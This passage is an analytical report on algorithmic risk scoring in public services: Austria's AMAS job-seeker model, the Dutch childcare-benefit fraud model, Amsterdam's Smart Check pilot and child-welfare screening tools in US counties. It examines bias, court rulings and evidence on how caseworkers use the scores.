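Allhutter and colleagues argue that such a system changes how advisers work and leaves unclear who is responsible for a discriminatory result. They studied technical papers, policy documents and official inquiries up to August 2019, but did not observe advisers. Their argument therefore concerns the role the AMS designed and cannot show how often advisers would have followed the score.

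### Describing the market and deciding who gets help

The AMS answered the charge of discrimination by saying the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. On this view, a negative number for women or older people reflects how employers have treated them, not a judgement by the AMS. The head of the AMS similarly defended counting care duties only for women, saying the data showed that these duties had minimal effects on men's prospects.

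Allhutter and colleagues reply that the model only approximates the market, using data, attributes and methods that people chose. They also object that it treats unemployment as a matter of personal characteristics and leaves out wider economic causes. The second objection is only partly right about the equation, since living in a type 4 or 5 region lowers the total more than being over 50 does. But an adviser can only offer the job seeker a service, and can't improve the region.

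To decide who should get a course, the AMS needs to know how much the course would improve each person's chance of finding work. Even a perfectly accurate prediction of their starting chance would not show this. Suppose a course raises one person's chance from 20 to 35 per cent and another's from 50 to 60 per cent. The first person has worse prospects and gains more. AMAS estimated only the starting chance, and the AMS used it as a stand-in for the gain.

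*Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation published by the Austrian economic research institute WIFO, tested this assumption. It found no systematic evidence that programmes worked less well for people with low predicted prospects than for those with medium prospects, and concluded that moving money from the low group to the middle would not bring the expected efficiency gains. This objection is stronger than the one about the minus sign because, even if the predictions are accepted, it leaves the AMS without a good reason to use them as planned.

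### Five years in court

The data protection authority banned AMAS on 16 August 2020, with effect from January 2021, unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. It argued that no law clearly allowed this kind of profiling and that the system broke the European Union's rule against decisions based solely on automated processing. The instructions that gave advisers the final decision were internal, and the authority thought that advisers with less time per interview might adopt the score without questioning it.

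The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. It found that the law governing the AMS was a sufficient basis for the system, and held that the European rule covered only decisions made without any human involvement. It treated the question of whether advisers would misuse the score as separate.

The authority appealed, and in December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside. It agreed that the AMS could lawfully process the data for this purpose. But two weeks earlier, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the European Court of Justice had ruled that a score can itself count as the decision. The Austrian judges applied this to AMAS and held that if the score largely determined a job seeker's group, it counted as the decision even though an adviser formally had the last word. They wrote that training might show that advisers also considered other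 things, but it did not rule out that the score was decisive. They sent the case back because the lower court had not established how advisers would use the score.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again, this time after examining the adviser's role. PPC Land reports that the court found advisers always interviewed the person first, could see an explanation of the score and could ask a colleague in their office to check it. Offices also tracked corrections so they could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the software's groups. The judges concluded that advisers were substantively involved and saw no sign that they would treat the score as decisive.

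The court barred an ordinary appeal but, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the authority could still try an extraordinary one. No ruling appears to have followed by December 2026. The AMS had won, but it had already deleted everything connected with the system in the autumn of 2020, at a loss of about 2.5 million euros. Its head, Johannes Kopf, told reporters that the AMS would not revive AMAS and that today one would probably use AI instead of the old regression.

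The judges relied largely on rules, training and safeguards for a system that never became compulsory nationwide. These show that advisers were allowed, and in some cases obliged, to depart from the score, but they can't show how often busy advisers would have done so.

### How often staff changed the profile in Poland

Poland did use such a system nationally. From 2014, software assigned unemployed people to one of three profiles after an interview, and the profile determined what help the job centre could offer. Staff could change the profile, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. In 2018 the country's Constitutional Tribunal objected that the government had set the rules in a ministerial regulation instead of a statute, and the profiles were abolished the following year.

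The low rate could mean that staff checked the profiles and agreed with them, or that they rarely checked. Austria's results suggest that staff who checked would have disagreed more often, though the two models were different. AMAS's predictions were wrong for 15 to 20 per cent of the people in its high and low groups, far more than one in a hundred. But an adviser cannot know at the interview which predictions will prove wrong, so even a careful one would correct only some of them.

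## Benefit claimants flagged for fraud checks in the Netherlands

Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefits did not see a file's score or the reason for it, whereas Austrian advisers could see a job seeker's score and discuss it with them. The Dutch officials knew only that the file had been sent to them for checking. A family could lose its whole benefit over a small mistake in the file.

The benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. Low-income families can receive up to 96 per cent of the cost and high-income families a third, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Toeslagen, the benefits department of the Dutch tax authority, pays the benefit in advance, then calculates the exact entitlement and reclaims any overpayment.

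### How the model picked files

From April 2013 to November 2019, Toeslagen ran its risk classification model every month, just before paying out childcare and housing benefits. The finance ministry explained the model to parliament in a letter, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Staff gave the model thousands of applications that reviewers had already judged correct or incorrect. It found features more common among the incorrect ones and gave each feature a weight. It then scored every new or changed application from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent scored below 0.2.

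The childcare version used dozens of indicators, including income, benefit debts, the number and age of the children, the distance between home and childcare, whether the applicant had a partner, and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A small parental contribution often raised the score because reviewers had found more mistakes in such applications.

Staff received the applications with the highest scores, and the number depended on how many reviewers were free. The data protection authority's investigation, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), recorded two versions of the rule. In one version reviewers got the 100 highest-scoring applications, and in the other they got all those scoring above 0.8, topped up with the next highest. According to a second letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*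 (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022), between 2014 and 2019 staff reviewed the childcare or housing benefit of about 79,000 people after the model selected them.

The model predicted which applications were incorrect, but an incorrect application is not necessarily fraudulent. The parent could have misread the form or claimed for a child who did not exist.

Payments normally went out unless someone stopped them, but a selected payment waited until a reviewer released it. New applicants could wait from one to several months. Amnesty International writes that selection led to benefits being suspended, while the ministry says that people already receiving a benefit kept the old amount and waited only for the increase they had asked for. Reviewers checked the application against the law and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. If a parent didn't send them, or Toeslagen failed to record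 them properly, the parent could lose money they were entitled to.

### Nationality inside and outside the model

Applicants without Dutch nationality got a higher score. Toeslagen had included this indicator because its staff had found more mistakes in these applications, and because a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and fraudulently claimed benefits in their names. Nationality could put an application at the top only in combination with other indicators.

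The model treated people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. Many accounts get this wrong. For example, O'Sullivan (2026) writes in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that the system penalised dual nationality. Toeslagen kept records of dual nationality that it had no right to keep, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the model didn't use them.

Toeslagen regularly retrained the model on files it had selected and on others drawn at random. As the data came to include more correct applications from non-Dutch people, the nationality indicator lost weight, and Toeslagen removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. Retraining therefore weakened this bias, whereas the visa tool's use of past refusals risked strengthening one. However, removing the indicator took more than five years, and nationality may still have had an indirect influence, for example through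 an indicator that used the age of a person's citizen service number to show how long they had been in the country.

The ministry later compared the people reviewers had checked with everyone receiving the benefits. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those checked. Low-income families receive the largest benefits, which explains part of the pattern, but the comparison can't show how much of the disparity was unwarranted. The ministry conceded that it could not rule out bias.

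Officials also used nationality when they looked for organised fraud. A joint team set up in 2013, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), investigated people suspected of arranging false claims, often through childcare agencies. In July 2013 an official requested monthly counts of applicants by nationality, to spot sudden increases. In two investigations staff requested data on every applicant of a particular nationality. People made these selections, which would have been discriminatory even without the model.

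The model's scores were meant to estimate the risk of a mistake, but they also reached officials who were looking for fraud. In 2022 the Dutch Ministry of Finance told parliament that a screening team had added the scores to its assessments of suspected abuse and could share them with CAF investigators. Four months earlier, the ministry had said that these investigations did not use the model.

### How a small mistake became a large debt

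The worst financial damage came after cases had been selected for review. Until the end of 2019, Toeslagen applied the law so strictly that reviewers could stop and reclaim a parent's benefit if a document was missing or the parent had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid.

Suppose a low-income family has childcare costs of 15,000 euros a year. The state pays 96 per cent, or 14,400 euros, and the parents owe the other 600 but pay only 500. A proportionate correction would treat the costs as 14,900 euros and reclaim 96 euros. Under the strict rule, the family could have to repay all 14,400 euros. A high-income family making the same mistake would have to repay about 5,000 euros, because it had received less.

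According to Amnesty International, parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters automatically received a second label, of deliberate intent or gross negligence, if they owed more than 3,000 euros. They could then no longer repay in instalments. Nobody checked whether the second label was true. Amnesty adds that the tax authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which rewarded officials for reclaiming as much as possible.

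A simple formula separates the effect of the model from that of the recovery rules:

average loss = chance of selection × chance that the reviewer finds a mistake × amount reclaimed

Suppose the model selects 1 per cent of one group and 3 per cent of another, and reviewers find a mistake in 30 per cent of the files from each. If a mistake costs 14,400 euros, the average loss is 43 euros per person in the first group and 130 in the second. If it costs 96 euros, as under proportionate rules, the averages are 29 cents and 86 cents. The second group still loses three times as much because the model selects its members three times as often, but both losses are 150 times smaller. Selecting families at random would have removed the discrimination but, without proportionate rules, would still have ruined a different set of families.

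### Resignation and compensation

In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families, but the government took several more years to accept how large the problem was. In July 2020 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that Toeslagen had discriminated by using nationality in the model and, separately, in its investigations of organised fraud. It found neither use necessary. For instance, a foreign applicant's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, which the model had no indicator for.

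According to Amnesty International's summary, a parliamentary inquiry that reported in December 2020 called the injustice unprecedented and found that for years parents had no chance of proving their innocence. The government resigned the following month. In October 2021 Amnesty described the model's use of nationality as racial profiling, but said explicitly that it did not attribute all the harm in the scandal to the model. A month later the data protection authority fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros. Its decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), covers the storage of dual nationalities as well as the two discriminatory uses, and records that the minister accepted the findings.

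According to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, more than 69,000 parents applied for compensation, and by the end of 2025 the government had assessed all the applications and paid out over 1.7 billion euros. In answers to the senate, published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the government put the average payment at about 40,400 euros per recognised victim. Around 60 per cent received the minimum of 30,000 euros.

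The flat minimum was meant to be quick and generous, but it led to new errors. People involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that officials had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, which also delayed help for actual victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the government will not reclaim the money.

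Parents whose losses exceeded their payment can ask for more. One foundation that handles these claims was completing about 300 a month in September 2026 and needed to reach 675 to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The bill may also grow, because on 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Three members of parliament put questions to the government about the ruling the next week (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

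### Amsterdam tries to build a fair score

Amsterdam knew about the scandal when it developed Smart Check, a program that scored welfare applications. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias and do better than its caseworkers. For *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports analysed the code and had the city run tests on its own data.

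Smart Check took over the first screening, in which staff normally decide which applications need an investigator. It used a type of model whose workings people can inspect, with 15 features that did not include nationality, ethnic background or gender. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

The model learned from past investigations, so its proxy target was an earlier caseworker's opinion that an application deserved investigation. The city admitted that this label was subjective. The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined those the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

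The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, one of several possible measures. The model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7 per cent of Dutch applicants. This gap existed even though the model did not use nationality, since other features can differ between the groups.

To reduce this bias, the city reweighted the training data. Suppose caseworkers had marked 40 of 100 people with a Western nationality and 60 of 100 people with a non-Western nationality as worth investigating. If each marked Western file counts as 1.25 files and each marked non-Western file as 0.83, both groups have the equivalent of 50 marked files. The weights are swapped for unmarked files, so each Western one counts as 0.83 and each non-Western one as 1.25. Features that only help to tell the two groups apart then no longer help to predict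 the mark. These numbers are invented, but the city adjusted the weights in the same directions.

| Selection | Who was wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch more than non-Dutch; women more than men |
| Original model, test | Non-Dutch about 30% more than Dutch; non-Western almost twice as often as Western |
| Reweighted model, test | Western and non-Western almost equal |
| Reweighted model, live | Dutch more than non-Dutch; women 22% more than men |

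The original model was more biased against vulnerable groups overall than the caseworkers were. After reweighting, it looked fairer than they did, although the gap between full-time parents and other people had widened. From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences.

In live use, the software was biased again, but in the opposite direction. The city also investigated more people, but the share of investigations that found something was almost the same as when caseworkers chose the cases. The city shelved the project in late November 2023.

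The threshold probably explains many of the extra investigations. More than half of the training files carried the mark, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. If a score of 0.56 meant a 56 per cent chance that a case deserved investigation when half of all cases did, the same evidence would mean a chance of only about 9 per cent when 7 per cent did. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but it would not necessarily have corrected the bias, which Lighthouse Reports could not readily explain. The trial also lasted only three months, so some of the reversal may be due to chance.

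### Did fair scoring fail, or did testing work?

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* supports the pessimistic reading. Amsterdam followed the usual advice on responsible AI, hired outside experts and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. The resulting system was still biased and no more effective than caseworkers. According to a story republished by the Pulitzer Center, Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had believed the early results showed that the approach was right.

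On the other reading, the city did what Toeslagen had failed to do. It measured who was wrongly flagged, found that the model fell short of its aims and stopped using it within months, whereas Toeslagen had used nationality for years. The city also let outsiders examine the model.

The test on past applications had suggested that the model was ready. The city discovered that it was not only during the live pilot, when real applicants were being investigated. Because the model completely replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Letting caseworkers screen a random half would have allowed a direct comparison. Ending the pilot did not make the selection fair, because caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men.

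Few agencies have measured even this much. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's CNAF, which pays family benefits and scores its claimants, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. CNAF therefore had no basis for saying that the score was unbiased, although the lack of an audit does not show that it was biased.

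Britain's welfare department did run such tests on a model that scores almost a million requests for benefit advances a year. Computer Weekly reports that internal documents obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch show consistent, statistically significant bias. Amnesty International (2026) reviewed risk profiling by states, including the Dutch and Danish systems for detecting benefit fraud, and concluded that such profiling had in many cases led to human rights violations.

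### What a flag tells the reviewer

A fraud flag prompts a reviewer to look for wrongdoing, whereas a low score in the Austrian system indicated to an adviser that a job seeker might need help. Even when reviewers see no score or explanation, they know the file was selected for a reason, and if the first few pages look fine, they assume the problem must be further on.

As in the visa example, closer checks also find more mistakes in honest people's files. Suppose an application must meet 20 requirements and an honest parent has a 2 per cent chance of making a harmless mistake on each. A reviewer who checks three requirements has a 6 per cent chance of finding a mistake, compared with 33 per cent for one who checks all 20. Under the Dutch recovery rules, a parent could have to repay the whole benefit because of one mistake.

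It is harder to establish how strongly a flag changes a reviewer's judgement. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, warns of automation bias and adds that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. But this warning is general, and Dutch reviewers had no score to defer to. The ministry's figures compare selected people with everyone else, so they cannot separate the effect of the flag from that of the file's contents.

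Evidence from Denmark suggests that investigators can clear people whom software has flagged. One Danish model uses nationality to look for people who have moved abroad while still claiming benefits. Amnesty found that 90 per cent of the cases opened because of this model turned out not to be fraud (Fortune, 2024), though this doesn't show whether investigators judged the remaining 10 per cent correctly. Even the people who are cleared have to go through an investigation first. One person told Amnesty that claimants lived as if a gun were always pointing at them, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

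The same doubt applies to Amsterdam's test results. If the experts knew the model had flagged the applications they re-examined, they may have found more of them suspicious than they otherwise would have. That would make the model look more accurate than it was.

Toeslagen later changed what a flag meant, in a design it tried on 500 housing benefit applications in 2021. Fixed rules flagged oddities such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession, which may only mean that the tenant doesn't know which figure to enter. The reviewer knew why the file was flagged and told the applicant. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the reviewer could then offer help with that one problem and had less reason to search the rest of the file for another.

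## Reports of child neglect scored in Allegheny County and elsewhere

The child-protection agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores reports of neglect before its staff decide which families to investigate. Flagging a family can lead to help, because an investigator may arrange services for them at home. As a last resort, the agency may ask a court to remove the children. A false positive puts a family through an unnecessary and intrusive visit, while a false negative can leave a child in danger.

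Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its program, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in August 2016. Black residents make up 13.5 per cent of the population, but about half of the reports involve a Black child, which is why much of the argument over the tool has been about race.

### From a phone call to a score

When a teacher, relative or neighbour reports a concern, a worker called a screener gathers the details and looks up the family in county records. State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it. For the other reports, which mostly allege neglect, the screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. The county investigated 44 per cent of these other reports between 2010 and 2019, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein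 and Vaithianathan, 2026).

The tool combines records on everyone named in the report, including parents, other adults in the household and alleged perpetrators. These cover earlier reports to the agency, court cases, time in jail, contact with other county services and the child's birth. Race is not an input, though screeners can often see it in the file. For each child, the tool estimates the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates, and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score in the household, and the investigators who visit the family are never shown the score.

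The tool predicts a child's removal from home as a proxy for serious harm. Its first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and it displayed the higher of the two scores. The county later dropped the prediction of new reports because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*.

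If the highest score is 18 or more and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screen shows a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number. Staff then investigate by default and need a supervisor's explicit approval to close the report. Since November 2018 the tool has also shown a low-risk notice, which recommends closing reports with low scores and no young children. Staff need no special approval to investigate these reports, so going against a low score takes less effort than going against a high one.

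Showing only the highest score also puts larger families at a disadvantage. Suppose each child has a 15 per cent chance of scoring 18 or more. A family with one child then has a 15 per cent chance of triggering the protocol. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a chance of

1 − 0.85³ = 0.39

or 39 per cent. The real difference is smaller, because siblings share most of their records and tend to have similar scores. But Rittenhouse and colleagues note that reports about Black children tend to involve more children, so this rule may affect Black families more often.

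In the tool's first two years, supervisors used their power to override it and closed the reports of 21 per cent of the children whose scores called for an investigation (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, 2022). Staff at Polish job centres, by comparison, changed fewer than 1 per cent of profiles.

### The gap between Black and white families

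Rittenhouse and colleagues compared about 80,000 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. They used the latest version of the model to score reports made since 2013, including those from before the tool existed, so that they could compare families with similar scores across the two periods. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. The rate was always higher for reports involving Black children.

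| Outcome | Gap before the tool | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, all reports | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| Investigation, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Removal of a child within three months | 3.5 | 1.7 |

The investigation gap shrank most among reports with the highest scores, where the default usually applied, and the reduction lasted. Across all reports, the gap narrowed sharply in the year the tool arrived but then widened again. This suggests that the default mattered more than the score itself. Screeners can gradually stop paying attention to a score, but they need a supervisor's approval each time they depart from the default.

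Some of the original gap could have reflected real differences in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore estimated the unwarranted gap, which is the gap between children with the same risk of ending up in foster care within six months if left at home. Nobody can observe this risk for every child, so they could only estimate a range. The unwarranted gap was between 8.8 and 10.4 points before the tool was introduced and between 6.2 and 7.2 points afterwards.

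The error rates give no sign that the gap shrank because decisions got worse, for example because the county missed more endangered Black children. Reports that the county closed and that were followed by a removal within six months fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent of all reports involving Black children, and from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent of those involving white children. Investigations without a removal in the next six months also became rarer overall, but they became more common among the highest-scoring reports. That increase is to be expected when investigation is the default, and it is a drawback unless those families received useful services.

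The evidence on removals is weaker than the evidence on investigations. To separate the tool's effect from other changes, Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse reports as a comparison group, because the county had to investigate all of them whatever the score. The 1.7-point reduction comes from this comparison and is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. They could not run the same check on the investigation gap, because every abuse report was investigated. Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that they built the tool under contract with the county and still work with the county on other projects.

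The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, a campaign group, objected that the county had reduced the disparity by investigating more white children rather than fewer children of colour (NCCPR 2019). Whether this is right depends on the period used for comparison. Cheng and colleagues compared the tool's first two years with the year and a half before. The share of children whose families were investigated rose by 9.3 percentage points for Black children and 11.6 for white children, so the gap narrowed in the way the campaigners describe. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' data, which start in 2010, the simplest before-and-after comparison shows the investigation rate falling by 4.0 percentage points for reports involving Black children and 0.7 for those involving white children. Cheng's team also counted children, while Rittenhouse's counted reports. Closing the gap by investigating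 more white families may be an improvement if investigations mostly protect children, but not if they mostly harm families.

### The tool alone, people alone, and both together

The title of Cheng and colleagues' paper credits workers with reducing disparities in algorithmic decisions, while Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the algorithm with reducing disparities in human decisions. Both can be right, because the first paper compares decisions workers made using the algorithm with those the algorithm would have made alone, and the second compares them with decisions workers made without it.

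Cheng and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. The county has never done this. The researchers used the scores the tool should have produced, because a technical fault had distorted some of the displayed scores.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
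|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

Workers using the tool had a smaller gap than either the tool alone or workers without it. The steps from the second row to the third are

Black children: 71.0 − 22.3 + 13.1 = 61.8

white children: 50.9 − 17.6 + 19.5 = 52.8

In each line, the first number is the share the tool alone would have picked, the second is the share it would have picked but workers closed, and the third is the share it would have closed but workers investigated. The paper gives the third number for white children as 29.5 in one place, but only 19.5 fits its totals. Workers disagreed with the tool in both directions for both groups. Overall, their decisions lowered the rate for Black children by 9 points and raised it slightly for white children.

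The gap for the tool alone depends on the threshold, and a threshold of 15 gives one of the largest gaps. But at every threshold from 10 to 20, Cheng and colleagues found a smaller gap when workers decided with the tool than for the tool alone. The fall from 11.3 to 9 points is harder to attribute to the tool, because the county and the state changed other policies around the same time. Rittenhouse and colleagues' longer series is better evidence for that comparison.

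To find out why workers disagreed with the tool, Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors. One screener wanted to close a report about a family with a long record, despite its maximum score of 20, because the child was already in custody. Another recommended investigating a report with a score of 11 because it combined alleged drug use, young children, missed school and untreated dental problems. Several workers said the tool gave too much weight to contact with public services, which is more common among Black families, and too little to the current allegation. A worker who corrected for this would narrow the racial gap even without thinking about race. Some workers did consciously allow for bias among the people who report families.

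The tool was more accurate than the workers. Its hypothetical decisions agreed with later removals and repeat reports in 51.0 per cent of cases, compared with 46.5 per cent for the workers' actual decisions. However, the tool was designed to predict these outcomes, while the workers were looking for more immediate dangers, such as an empty fridge or a parent too drunk to look after a child. The decisions can also change the outcomes, since an investigation makes a removal more likely.

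### When the score on the screen was wrong

For roughly the first year and a half, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, so the displayed score was sometimes too high or too low. This fault let researchers test whether screeners just followed the number. If two reports both showed a 10 but one should have shown a 16, screeners who looked only at the number would be equally likely to investigate either.

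*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that screeners were more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low, confirming an earlier study by De-Arteaga and colleagues. The screeners must have noticed something other than the score, which is plausible because they could read most of the records behind it. But most of the errors were small, so this does not show how well they would catch a badly wrong score.

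*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that senior screeners investigated more often than junior ones when reports had similar characteristics and scores, and that less experienced staff followed the score more closely. Many of the senior staff had learned to screen before the tool existed. Child-protection agencies have high staff turnover, so a county may become less able to correct the tool as these people leave.

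### Random access to the score in Colorado

A before-and-after comparison can mix up the effect of a tool with the effects of other changes. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided this with a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, covering 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about six workers reviewed each report. They could see a score from 1 to 20, again predicting removal within two years, for only about half of the households, chosen at random. There was no default, and the teams were free to ignore the score.

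Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from the whole state. This makes their result more convincing than one based on removals, which the agency itself decides. When teams had access to the score, children later had an average of 0.034 fewer hospital admissions for injury than the control group's average of 0.166, a reduction of 21 per cent, although the paper's abstract gives 29 per cent. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. A broader index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 5 times in 100.

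Teams with the score chose different children to investigate, although they did not investigate more families or investigate high-scoring children more often. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than the corresponding children in the control group. Among the children they did investigate, investigators found injuries in about 11 per cent, compared with 6 per cent without the score.

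The meeting notes suggest that the score helped by letting workers consider what the caller had said in light of the family's history, instead of spending their few minutes working that history out. With the score available, they more often mentioned siblings, custody, and whether a problem was new or old. The score contained no information about the current allegation, so workers still had to assess that themselves. Almost all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those in which workers expressed uncertainty in the notes. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any score would have helped by reminding workers to think about history.

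The trial's findings on equality are much less certain. Without the tool, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with such scores. With the tool, the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and one of the groups in this comparison had only 23 children, so a single decision could move its rate by more than 4 percentage points. The tool also appeared to reduce differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income by 50 to 80 per cent, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but this came from an error in how a statistics command handled the data.

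No group in the trial had its cases decided by the score alone, so Grimon and Mills used a simulation to estimate the best results an automatic rule could have achieved. Workers with the score did at least as well at preventing harm, though this estimate is imprecise, and produced smaller disparities than the rule did. The simulation also suggested that requiring teams to investigate every child above a certain score would not have helped, because the workers were good at recognising high-scoring children who would come to little harm.

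The Colorado and Allegheny County studies measured different things, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. In Allegheny County, the default appears to have produced much of the improvement. A default makes staff treat similar scores alike, which can narrow a racial gap even if it sends investigators to some families who don't need them. Preventing injuries depends on knowing which child is in danger now, and the score gives little information about that. An agency could therefore gain consistency from a default but lose some of the judgement that made the Colorado tool useful.

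### Scores during an investigation

Some counties show the score to the staff handling an investigation, but Allegheny County hides it from them. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of showing the score to supervisors in Northampton County, covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who received the score with the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided them with more services. Little changed for lower-risk children. Access to the score also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

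Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities, which is a weaker result than finding that it reduced them. The fall in later reports is encouraging but harder to interpret than a fall in injuries, because some reports would stop once a child moved to a foster home, even if the child had been safe with their family.

Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, studied a much larger group of agencies, covering 121 counties in eight states, and found that adopting such tools during investigations reduced confirmed cases of maltreatment by only about 1 per cent. The reduction was mainly among low-risk children, and among Black and Hispanic children. This is evidence that scores don't always expose minorities to more intervention. But fewer confirmed cases could mean that staff stopped labelling harmless situations as maltreatment, or that they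 overlooked some real harm.

### Workers who set the score aside

Workers can also see a score and do nothing with it. The child welfare agency in Douglas County, Colorado, let researchers record its screening meetings soon after it introduced a scoring tool. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of discussions about 207 reports. The screening team could see a score for some of these reports.

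The workers paid attention mainly to very high and very low scores. They found the middle of the scale uninformative, and one said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, which could have helped them interpret a 12, but they never discussed it. When a score matched their own view, they took it as confirmation and moved on. When it didn't, they usually discounted it, saying that the tool relied too much on the past, overweighted factors such as alcohol or lacked information about the family's current situation.

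Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of the score, both towards more intervention. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse but looked again at unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 on a report of sexual abuse led the team to alert colleagues who were already dealing with the family. Across all the reports, scores and decisions were not significantly related.

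The tool may still be useful despite that last result, since the relationship was also flat in Grimon and Mills's trial, where injuries fell. One difference may be when workers saw the score. In the trial, teams looked it up after hearing the allegation and then discussed what to do. In Douglas County, workers were supposed to reach an initial view before looking. This order protects them from simply following the score, but it also means they see it after they have stopped looking for information. No study has compared the two orders directly, and the Douglas County workers were still new to the tool and knew that researchers were recording them.

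Further evidence comes from a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, the system could display scores in the morning meetings but not in the afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to study about 130,000 observations, each a child named in a report. They estimated that access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk children and sent more of the remaining cases to a less formal assessment. Access made no clear difference for high-risk children, and the effects faded with time.

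However, the morning and afternoon meetings were not equivalent. Morning teams sent on 48 per cent of cases and afternoon teams 37 per cent. The researchers could not fully check whether the two had differed before the tool arrived, because they lacked reliable time-of-day labels for that period. Still, a fading effect fits what happened to the overall gap in Allegheny County. Vaithianathan helped to develop the tools in both places, and a researcher trying to promote them would probably not report modest effects.

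### Does removal measure harm?

A common objection to these tools is that they predict what the agency will do to a family, not what will happen to the child. Screeners in Allegheny County told Cheng and colleagues that courts sometimes place children in foster care because of conflict with a parent, without abuse or neglect, and that many children in real danger stay at home with support. Because only the agency can start a removal, its involvement makes the predicted outcome more likely.

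Suppose 10 per cent of children in each of two groups suffer serious harm. The agency removes half of the harmed children in the first group and 30 per cent in the second, so the removal rates are 5 per cent and 3 per cent. The difference may arise because the agency offers the second group's families more help at home. A model that predicts removal perfectly will give the first group higher scores, although its children are in no greater danger.

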